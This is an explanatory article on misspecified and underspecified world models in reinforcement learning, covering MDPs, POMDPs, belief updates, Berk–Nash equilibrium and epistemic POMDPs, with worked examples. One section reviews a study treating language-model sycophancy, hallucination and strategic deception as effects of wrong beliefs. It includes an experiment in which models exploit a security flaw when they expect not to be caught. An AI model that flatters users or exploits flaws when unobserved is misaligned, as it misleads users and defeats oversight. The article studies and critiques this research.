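# Misspecified and Underspecified World Models in Reinforcement Learning

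## Agents, models of the environment, and hidden state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. To choose well, it needs a world model, which is an account of how the environment will respond to its actions. A misspecified world model is, roughly, a wrong one, in that no version the agent could learn is right. An underspecified world model is, roughly, an incomplete one, in that the evidence fits several versions that call for different actions and the agent has ended up with one of them. An agent with either fault may do well for a long time and then fail in a situation that its sensors do not distinguish from others.

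### States, actions and rewards

The basic vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical description of a series of decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the part of its situation that the future depends on, which here is just the battery charge, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go and recharge. Its *reward* is 1 for each can, and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue the robot.

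A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. If the robot searches on a low battery, for instance, there is some probability that the charge stays low and some probability that it runs out. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The *return* is the total reward the agent collects, usually with a discount on later rewards:

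$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward more for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot searches on a low battery, finds one can for a reward of 1, then searches again and runs out of power for a reward of −3. Its return over those two steps is 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −1.7, although the first reward was positive. The agent must maximise expected return, so it has to take into account where an action leads as well as its immediate reward.

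The Markov assumption is a strong one. It requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* usefully treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. If an old battery drains faster than a new one, "high" and "low" don't meet the requirement, because two robots that both read "high" face different futures. The designer has left the battery's age out of the state.

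### Hidden state and belief

Few agents outside board games can observe the whole state. Most receive only an *observation*, which is whatever their sensors report. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot navigating a large office building. Its sensors sometimes report a T-junction as an L-junction, and it may be able to determine with near certainty that it is in the north-east corner of a floor, but not whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. The floor number is *hidden state* because it affects what will happen next but the sensors do not report it. An agent acts under *partial observability* when some of the state is hidden from it.

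The standard description of the robot's problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. For the hallway robot, these would include the probability of seeing an L-junction when the junction is really a T.

A robot that responds only to its latest observation must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs memory to tell them apart. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) therefore defines a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Zhu notes that memory can help even an agent that sees the full physical state, because past movements carry information about which environment the agent is in. For example, a robot may be unable to distinguish a polished floor from any other until it has tried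 to turn on it.

The classical approach is for the agent to summarise this history as a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a small example in which four cells lie in a row and the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look identical. Its moves go the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. At the start it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4.

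The robot moves east and does not see the goal. Updating the belief takes two steps. The first is prediction: push each probability through the transition model. Cell 1 sends most of its third to cell 2, cell 2 sends most of its third to the goal, and cell 4 mostly stays put against the wall. The second is correction: the robot did not see the goal, so strike out the goal's share and scale the rest back up to a total of 1. The result is 10% for cell 1, 45% for cell 2 and 45% for cell 4. After another move east, still with no goal in sight, the figures are 10%, 16% and 74%. In symbols, the new belief $b'$ in a state $s'$, after action $a$ and observation $o$, is

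$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ is the transition model and $O$ the rule for observations.

An agent needs no memory beyond a correctly computed belief, because nothing else in its history would improve its decisions. But the belief depends on $T$ and $O$, which both come from the agent's model. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the belief gives the true probabilities because they assume a correct model of the world. In the row of cells, the robot's wheels might slip so that moves go the intended way only half the time, while its model still assumes 90%. After two moves without seeing the goal, the robot's belief would then put 74% on cell 4, when the true probability is 17%. The robot's arithmetic is correct and it has used all its evidence, so the error comes from the model.

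Solving a POMDP exactly is intractable in general for a fixed number of steps, and no algorithm can do it for an unlimited number (*Belief-State Engine*, 2026). Working systems therefore approximate, and many modern ones train a neural network to compress the history into a short list of numbers that stands in for the belief. The network may drop information the agent needs, depending on what it learned to predict. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact the agent needs to choose the safe action.

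### Three uses of a world model

The term "world model" has a narrow sense and a broad one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) traces it to a control system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, the term often still means little more than a learned transition model with a reward predictor attached. Elsewhere it covers many kinds of general-purpose simulators. For studying agents' mistakes, it is useful to define a world model functionally, as the agent's explicit or implicit account of how the environment responds to its actions.

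Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of using an explicit one, and an error in the model does its damage differently in each.

The most direct use of a model is planning. When it must act, the agent runs candidate sequences of actions through the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In the usual routine, as Zhu describes it, the agent then carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Frequent replanning compensates for many small prediction errors, but it doesn't protect the agent when the first action is disastrous.

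A model can also replace the environment during training. It generates imagined experience, which the learning algorithm uses to improve a policy much as it would use real experience. Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation it had learned, and Zidan and colleagues credit this work with reviving the idea. Training in a model is attractive because real robots are slow and break things. The finished policy may no longer use the model, but Wang and colleagues observe that it can keep the biases it learned from it.

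Developers also use world models to test a finished policy without putting a real machine at risk. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six general-purpose robot policies this way, with 90 matched sessions for each, or 540 evaluations in all. For each session, the world model received the opening image and the policy's sequence of actions, then generated a video of what would follow. GPT-5 watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates closely tracked the real ones across the six policies, with a correlation of 0.983.

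That is good evidence that the model can predict the results of actions like those. But six policies is a small sample, and because the model received each action sequence in full, the policies never had to react to its predictions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

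Developers of driverless cars want to test them in new states. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, presented a generative driving simulator whose sample scenes include a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the standing water. Such scenes are rare on the road, and staging one with passengers would be reckless. But the test isn't of much use unless the simulator correctly predicts what happens to a car that drives into the water, and a realistic image of a flood doesn't guarantee that it will.

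### Agents with no explicit model

Many agents have no explicit model. "Model-free" methods train a policy directly on experience without building a predictor of the environment. It is still reasonable to speak of these agents' world models, and another example from Kaelbling and colleagues helps show why.

An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger's growl, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening only when it is more than 90% sure that the door is safe. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until one side has two more growls than the other, then open the opposite door. A program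 can follow that rule with only a counter, without storing probabilities, a transition model or a belief.

But the right lead depends on how reliable listening is. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut that reliability from 85% to 65%, the best rule changed from a lead of two to a lead of five. So an agent that waits for a lead of two behaves as if it had a model in which hearing is fairly reliable. That assumption appears in its program only as the number two, but it can be wrong just as a model can. If hearing is only 65% reliable, a lead of two makes the chosen door safe with a probability of only about 78%, and opening it loses nearly 15 on average.

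An agent without an explicit model acts as if it had one in the sense that its choices are the ones that would be best if the environment worked in a particular way. Those choices are usually consistent with a range of models. For example, a lead of two is presumably still best if hearing is slightly more or less accurate than 85%. The range narrows as the agent masters more goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for fully observed environments, and Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to hidden state in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

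### Wrong models, incomplete models and a flooded road

Suppose the robot in the office building can store only one floor plan, which it uses on every floor, and the seventh floor has an extra wall. More driving will change the plan, but no single plan can be right for both the fourth floor and the seventh, so the model will stay wrong however much data the robot collects. Now suppose the robot has a separate plan for each floor, and one floor has a door it has never tried. Its data fit a plan in which the door is locked and a plan in which the door is open equally well, and its software contains one of the two. This model is incomplete, and the robot could find out which plan is right by pushing the door. The next two sections make this distinction precise.

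A simple example can illustrate both faults. A car comes to standing water across the road and can either drive through it or take another road. Driving through earns a reward of 1 if the water is shallow and −100 if it is deep, while taking another road earns 0. The car's sensors detect the water's surface but not its depth, so the depth is hidden state. The water is never deep after light rain, but it is deep in 2% of cases after heavy rain.

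Let $p$ be the probability that the water is deep. Driving through earns 1 with probability $1 - p$ and loses 100 with probability $p$, so its expected reward is

$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 100 = 1 - 101p.$$

Rerouting is worth 0 whatever the depth. Driving through therefore pays only if $p$ is below 1 in 101, a little under 1%.

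## Misspecified models, where no learnable version is right

Suppose the model used by the car at the flooded road has no variable for rainfall. The car can learn only a single number $\theta$, the probability that standing water is deep, which it uses in all weather. The true probability is 0 after light rain and 2% after heavy rain, so every value of $\theta$ is wrong in at least one of these cases. More driving won't fix this, because the problem is in the model class, the set of models the car can choose from.

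*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) defines an agent as correctly specified if the true transition model is among those it considers possible, and misspecified otherwise. The paper measures how far a model is from the truth using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from statistics.

### Measuring the distance from the truth

The divergence compares the probabilities that a model gives to outcomes with the true ones. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. Then average these numbers, counting each outcome as often as it really happens:

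$$D(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

Here $Q$ is the true distribution, $Q_\theta$ is the model and $y$ runs over the outcomes. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. So $\theta = 0$, which is exactly right after light rain, has infinite divergence after heavy rain.

A model makes predictions about many situations, so its overall distance from the truth is an average over them. If $m(s,a)$ is the share of the data that comes from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the average is

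$$K(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

A model class is misspecified if, given data from every situation, the smallest $K$ any of its members can reach is above zero. If heavy rain accounts for 5% of the car's encounters with standing water, the smallest $K$ is about 0.003, at $\theta$ = 0.1%.

To be correctly specified, a model class must contain one version that fits every situation at once. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) correctly defines misspecification as a truth that lies outside the model class, but then offers a more practical test that is too narrow. The test is to look for a single action whose results no member of the class can match. If we applied it to each kind of weather separately, the rain-blind car would pass as correctly specified, because $\theta = 0$ fits light rain perfectly and $\theta = 2\%$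 fits heavy rain perfectly. The paper's main example would pass too.

### Noise, scarce data and wrong rewards

Noise alone doesn't make a model misspecified. Nobody can predict a fair coin flip, but a model that gives heads a probability of 50% is exactly right, with a divergence of zero. However, an agent often can't tell noise from the limits of its own model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) points out that whatever is too complex for the model will look random to the agent. Atari 2600 video games, for example, are fully deterministic, yet human players often take them to be random. Similarly, the rain-blind car sees deep water as a random event that happens at one crossing in a thousand.

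Misspecification differs from scarce data, which an agent can fix by collecting more. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) separates the two problems in a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Over $N$ runs of a task, and leaving out factors for the size of the problem, the bound grows as $\sqrt{N} + N\zeta$, where $\zeta$ measures the misspecification. Dividing by $N$ gives the loss per run, $1/\sqrt{N} + \zeta$. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 cuts the first term from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. This is an upper limit, so a misspecified agent may lose less. Also, $\zeta$ only has to bound the model's error on average over the situations that a policy reaches, so the model can be badly wrong about places where the agent never goes.

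The car's rewards of 1 and −100 are what its designers intend, but the car misjudges how often the −100 will come. Even a perfect reward function does not fix a wrong model of the dynamics. Talvitie shows this with a simple game in which a spaceship shoots at targets, for 20 points if it hits the centre and 10 if it hits elsewhere. The agent's model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it, and the patch is too small to include a bullet just below the target. As a result, the model sometimes predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never displays. A reward function can be right about every real image and still assign any value to this one. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with the "perfect" reward function could fail catastrophically, while a reward function trained on the model's own flawed images could support good plans.

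### Which wrong model a learner ends up with

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate model and updates it as evidence comes in. If the truth isn't among the candidates, the learner generally settles on the one with the smallest $K$. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) sketch why in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assigned to it. The logarithm of that ratio is, on average, the difference between their values of $K$. The odds against the model with the larger $K$ therefore grow exponentially with the amount of data, however small the difference.

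Say the rain-blind car has crossed standing water 1,000 times and found it deep once. Its evidence then favours a risk of 0.1% over a risk of 1% by about 840 to 1. After 5,000 crossings, five of them deep, the odds are hundreds of trillions to one. The car becomes more and more certain of a number that is wrong in both kinds of weather. (Ties are an exception. If a learner allows a fair coin only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, the two candidates are equally far from the truth, and its belief never settles.)

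This certainty lowers the car's reward by only about 0.05 per encounter. The car learns the average risk over its encounters, 5% × 2% = 0.1%. That is well below 1 in 101, the risk above which rerouting is better, so it always drives through and earns 1 − 101 × 0.001 = 0.899 per encounter. A car that took account of rain would drive through after light rain and reroute after heavy rain, earning 0.95 per encounter. The first car's forecast of its own average reward is still exactly right.

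Now move the car to a region where heavy rain accounts for half of the encounters. It goes on driving through, and earns

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 101 \times 0.02) = -0.01$$

per encounter, against a possible 0.5. If it relearned from scratch in the new region, it would arrive at a risk of 1%. That is just above the threshold, so it would then reroute every time and earn 0. No value of $\theta$ gets it to 0.5.

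The best-fitting model can also change when the roads and the weather stay the same, because the weights $m(s,a)$ depend on who is driving. The car learns the depth of water only from crossings. If, for example, its training data come from human drivers who turn back from three out of four flooded roads after heavy rain, only 1.3% of the recorded crossings follow heavy rain. The drivers' caution thus lowers the best-fitting risk from 0.1% to 0.026%. A correctly specified model doesn't have this problem, because the truth has a divergence of zero in every situation and so fits best under any weights, as long as every situation has some weight.

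### Berk–Nash equilibrium

An agent that learns from its own experience chooses its own weights. Its policy determines its data, its data determine which model fits best, and that model determines its next policy. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a point at which this loop reproduces itself. Esponda and Pouzo named it after the game theorist John Nash and the statistician Berk, who studied what happens to beliefs when the truth is not among the candidates. For a Markov decision process, one can check a policy in three steps:

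1. Let the policy run until the share of time it spends on each state and action is steady.
2. Find the member of the model class that fits best under those shares. If several tie, any mixture of them will do.
3. Work out which policy would be best if that model were true.

If the third step can return the policy used in the first, that policy is an equilibrium. It is optimal under the agent's beliefs, and the evidence the agent collects gives it no reason to revise them.

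Esponda and Pouzo's paper on Markov decision processes gives the example of a worker who must decide which job offers to accept. Employers fire more people in bad times, when offers are also rare, but the worker assumes the chance of an offer is always the same. Some of the worker's searches start after refusing an offer, which can happen at any time, and others start after being fired, which happens mostly in bad times. Suppose the chance of a new offer is 50% after a refusal and 30% after a firing. If the two kinds of search are equally common, the worker estimates the chance at 40%. This is too low for deciding whether to refuse an offer, so the worker accepts wages that would be better refused. With fewer refusals, a larger share of the searches follow firings. If that share reaches four in five, the estimate drops to 34%, and the worker accepts even lower wages. The estimate stops falling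 when the worker's choices produce a mix of searches that yields the same estimate again.

The loop may never settle on a single action. In Esponda and Pouzo's original paper, a seller can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2 it sells 34 units on average, for revenue of 68. At 10 it sells 2 units, for revenue of 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but all the lines it will consider are too flat. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line matches the 34 sales and predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so it cuts the price again. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. However much sales data it collects, it keeps returning to a price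 that earns 20 instead of 68.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle. For Markov decision processes, when the agent cares enough about the future, their result also requires that the agent believes it has nothing left to learn. At least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the model class meets mild conditions. With infinitely many states and actions there may be none, as *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes with Infinite Spaces* (2022) shows for a process that has no steady state.

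### Epistemic Traps

Xu and colleagues apply this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and strategic deception are the rational behaviour of agents with misspecified world models, rather than training glitches.

In their model of sycophancy, a user says something false, and the agent can agree or correct it. The agent learns one number, $\theta$, the probability that agreeing wins approval, and assumes that correcting wins approval with probability $1 - \theta$, so it cannot represent a user who likes both.

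Suppose agreeing really wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns that $\theta$ is 60%, infers that correcting would work only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects infers that agreeing would work only 10% of the time, and keeps correcting. Both habits are equilibria, though agreeing wins much less approval. If agreeing really works 20% of the time and correcting 40%, neither habit is stable. An agent that agrees infers that correcting would work 80% of the time and switches. It then finds that correcting works 40% of the time, infers 60% for agreeing, and switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only behaviour that can persist exactly when it wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins it less than half the time. For an agent with a correct model, correcting would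 only need to win approval more often than agreeing.

They tested this on six language models: two versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, the model read a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and chose to agree with it or correct it. It then received a score of 0 or 1, with probabilities the researchers had set. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt listed the last ten. The results followed the predicted pattern. The models rarely agreed with the false claim when only correcting it had a high chance of scoring 1, and nearly always agreed when only agreeing did. When both choices had a high chance, the models' behavior by the end varied widely between runs. The models switched between the choices most often when both had a low chance.

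Xu and colleagues write that these experiments "definitively" rule out "standard equilibrium models", but the standard model they compare against is an agent that already knows both probabilities. A learner with a correct model class could also get stuck if its ten remembered rounds were all agreements and gave it no evidence about honesty. Its model would be incomplete rather than wrong. An even simpler agent, which repeats whatever just scored 1 and switches after a 0, would also switch often when both actions score badly and seldom when both score well. So the results are consistent with a misspecified model, but also with other explanations. Xu and colleagues assume that the language models confuse approval with agreement, but they did not measure this. Their account of hallucination uses the same mathematics with "fluent" in place of "agreeing", and the experiment they describe does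 not test it separately.

The deception experiment provides weaker evidence. The model could report a security flaw for a sure 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points if it got away with it and −100 if it was caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only when the risk of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied the true risk from 0 to 100% and used the system prompt to give the models one of three outlooks. Overconfident models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. Pessimistic models almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third group, told to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%, fell in between. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the actual risks. But they told the overconfident models in the prompt that the risk was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief,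 even after failures". The models followed these instructions, so their behavior is weak evidence about beliefs that a model acquires in training.

Misspecification may not be what causes the agents' behavior. By Xu and colleagues' own analysis, the behavior depends on which side of the 45% threshold an agent's permitted beliefs fall, and whether those beliefs include the true risk is "irrelevant". The overconfident agent is certainly misspecified when exploiting is a mistake, since it can't believe in any risk above 10%. The other two agents can behave the same way whether or not their range includes the true risk.

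In all of these tests the language models' weights stayed fixed, so any learning happened within the prompt. The theorems are sound for the agents they describe, but it is still an open question whether training turns real language models into such agents.

### Wrong models that lead to right actions

If the true risk of capture is 60%, the pessimistic agent's model is wrong, because it only allows risks of at least 90%. But reporting the flaw is still the right choice at 60%. Similarly, the rain-blind car would lose nothing by ignoring rain if water were deep in 0.5% of cases after heavy rain instead of 2%, because crossing would then be the best choice in any weather.

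Two wrong models of the same thing can also differ in how much harm they cause. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker under a progressive income tax who doesn't realise that the tax rate on extra income rises with income. If the worker assumes a fixed charge plus a constant rate, the best-fitting rate is the true average rate on an extra unit of income at the worker's current effort, so the worker chooses the optimal effort. If the worker assumes a constant rate and no fixed charge, the best-fitting rate is the average rate on all income, which is lower, so the worker works too hard.

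*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) examines when a learner can count on this kind of luck. In its example, two slot machines pay 20 and 3, but the learner assumes that the first pays exactly three times as much as the second. Its estimates range from 9 and 3 to 20 and 6.7, depending on which machine it has played more, and it always picks the first machine. It would still do so if the true payoffs were 20 and 18, even though at least one estimate would be off by 8.5 or more and the payoffs differ by only 2. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that when every possible mix of data leads to the right choice, the average loss of standard learning algorithms shrinks towards zero. They find a similar condition for Markov decision processes.

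This is a counterexample to the idea that misspecification always hurts performance, but it depends on the learner's rigid assumption happening to favour the better machine, which is a demanding condition. If the second machine paid 25, the same learner would stay with the first one forever.

Designers can also aim for harmless errors on purpose. Many planning methods start with a guess $v(s)$ at the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there, and improve it in repeated steps. One step, a Bellman update, replaces the guess with the expected reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

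$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm (2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions gets the same results from either model, however much the models differ otherwise. Grimm argues that this explains the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves but doesn't reconstruct the screen.

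*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts poorly what a camera in the room will record. But it gives every policy its correct value, because the agent's rewards don't depend on the static.

When a model class is too small to contain the true model, it makes sense to devote its limited capacity to what affects decisions. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2021) adjusts a model's parameters to raise the agent's return directly, instead of maximizing the likelihood of the observed data. In a problem with two states and two actions, this method achieved a higher return than maximum likelihood when the model class was too small to represent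 the environment. On other tasks, some of its models predicted the environment worse than a random model but were still useful for learning values. Dann and colleagues train a simulator to shrink the largest gap, over all policies, between a policy's value in the simulator and in reality, because planners tend to exploit a model's errors. In their experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

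The weakness of this approach is that a model is equivalent only for particular purposes. Dann and colleagues warn against matching only the value of the best policy, because the model may then be arbitrarily wrong about every other policy and no help if one of them becomes the best. Changing the agent's reward can cause the same problem. If the lucky car started to carry passengers, its designers might raise the penalty for deep water from 100 to 1,000. Crossing would then be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 0.1%. In the world where heavy rain brings deep water 0.5% of the time, the car should therefore reroute after heavy rain, but it would still cross because the risk in its model is 0.025% in all weathers.

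A better way of fitting the model also can't give the car a behaviour that its model class doesn't allow. If the model has one number for all weathers, the car must either always drive through or always reroute. In the original example, with heavy rain at half of all encounters, training for return would make the car always reroute, which earns 0, rather than always drive through, which earns −0.01. The car can't earn 0.5 unless its model can represent rain.

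## Underspecified models, where several versions fit the evidence

An agent that is able to learn the right model, unlike the rain-blind car, can still end up with a wrong one that fits its evidence just as well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for machine learning in general. It calls a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well in testing. The developer gets one of them, and it may behave very differently from the others in use.

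One of their examples is an epidemic. A standard model has two unknown numbers: the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person passes on the disease while almost everyone is still susceptible, and the average length $D$ of an infection. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I,$$

so early case counts reveal the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but not the two numbers separately. Suppose cases grow by about 10% a day. That fits $\beta = 0.2$ with infections lasting 10 days, and it fits $\beta = 0.6$ with infections lasting 2 days. In the first case each infected person initially infects two others, and at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once. In the second, each infects 1.2 others and the peak is about 1.5%. A program that fits the model to early data will return one such pair, and which one may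 depend on where its search started.

The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same data in their summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images. Their accuracy was practically identical on the standard test images. On pixelated, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, it varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests, and a copy that did well on one kind of corruption did not necessarily do well on another. A larger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern.

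D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so looking for grass helps to identify cows. Every top-scoring classifier will then use the grass, because one that ignored it would score lower. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a classifier that would work in deployment scores just as well as one that would fail. The rain-blind car in a wetter region is also a case of mismatch, because any copy retrained on the old roads would learn the same risk of 0.1%.

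Retraining with new seeds can therefore expose underspecification. If the behaviour changes from run to run, the pipeline did not determine it. But consistent behaviour does not rule out underspecification. All 50 copies might share a fault because the training algorithm favours a certain kind of solution, even though a better one fits the data equally well.

### Gaps in an agent's experience

A world model is also a predictor, and it has no evidence about situations that the data-collecting policy never reached. These situations have zero weight in the average divergence $K$ from the previous section, so the model's predictions there don't affect $K$. All the versions that are right everywhere else tie for the lowest $K$. The true model is one of them, if the model class contains it, but nothing in the data favours it. More data of the same kind won't break the tie, but a few observations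 from the missing situations might.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't act in the environment until training is over. In the paper's simplest example, an agent chooses between two slot machines. The data contain many plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, and none of the second. The researchers fitted a set of reward models to these data. The models' predictions were very similar for the first machine but differed for the second, where their estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large.

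If the car at the flooded road estimates a separate risk of deep water for each kind of weather, its model class contains the truth, which is a risk of 0 after light rain and 2% after heavy rain. But if the car is trained only in light rain, the data fix the first risk at 0 and leave the second undetermined. Model A puts the risk after heavy rain at 0, and model B puts it at 2%. Both models score perfectly on everything the car has seen, and a held-out test from the same roads in light rain can't distinguish them.

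If half of the car's encounters with standing water then come after heavy rain, a car with model A will always drive through and earn −0.01 per encounter, as the rain-blind car did. A car with model B will drive through after light rain, reroute after heavy rain and earn 0.5 per encounter. Changing the value of one number already in model A would let its car earn 0.5 too, which the rain-blind car had no way to do.

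### The epistemic POMDP

The car can keep both models and give each a probability. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent unsure which model is correct faces a problem of hidden state, even if its sensors show it everything around it.

They imagine a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the best policy there is to follow the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though this was worse than using the map in every training zoo.

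The robot can see the whole map, but it doesn't know the correct rule for turning maps into locations. Several rules fit all the training maps but give different locations for the new one. Which rule is true affects what will happen when the robot opens a door, and the robot's sensors can't detect it, so the rule is hidden state by definition. A better camera would help a robot that can't see the otters, but this robot needs more zoos to train in.

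Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*, from the Greek word for knowledge. The agent starts with a prior $P(M)$, a probability for each environment $M$ that it might be in. The training evidence $\mathcal{D}$ turns this into a posterior:

$$P(M \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid M)\, P(M).$$

Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws one environment $M$ from the posterior.
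2. The agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends. It observes the ordinary state $s$, but not which environment it is in.
3. The full state is therefore the pair $(M, s)$. The first part stays fixed, and the second changes according to the transition model of $M$.

A policy's return in this POMDP is its average return over the environments that are still possible, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$,

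$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, when the agent acts in the real environment. If the true environment was drawn from the prior, then its distribution given the evidence $\mathcal{D}$ is the posterior, so both quantities average the return of $\pi$ over the same distribution. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy.

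For the car, let $w$ be the probability of model B. Driving through after heavy rain has an expected reward of

$$1 - 101 \times 0.02\,w = 1 - 2.02\,w,$$

which is below zero once $w$ passes about 0.495. A car that weighs both models on a single encounter will therefore reroute after heavy rain if it considers B about as likely as A. It doesn't need to know which model is right.

### Why the best policy is process of elimination

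An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to show how badly this kind of policy can do in an epistemic POMDP. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose its category from ten options. The episode ends if the guess is correct. Otherwise the agent gets a reward of -1, sees the same picture and guesses again, up to 20 times.

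In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, which is optimal when the answer is right. When it got a new picture wrong, it gave the same wrong answer until time ran out. Another agent started guessing at random after its first mistake, and a third worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

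Suppose the evidence gives a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress. An agent that guesses "shirt" 20 times in a row makes 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", stopping when it is right, makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average.

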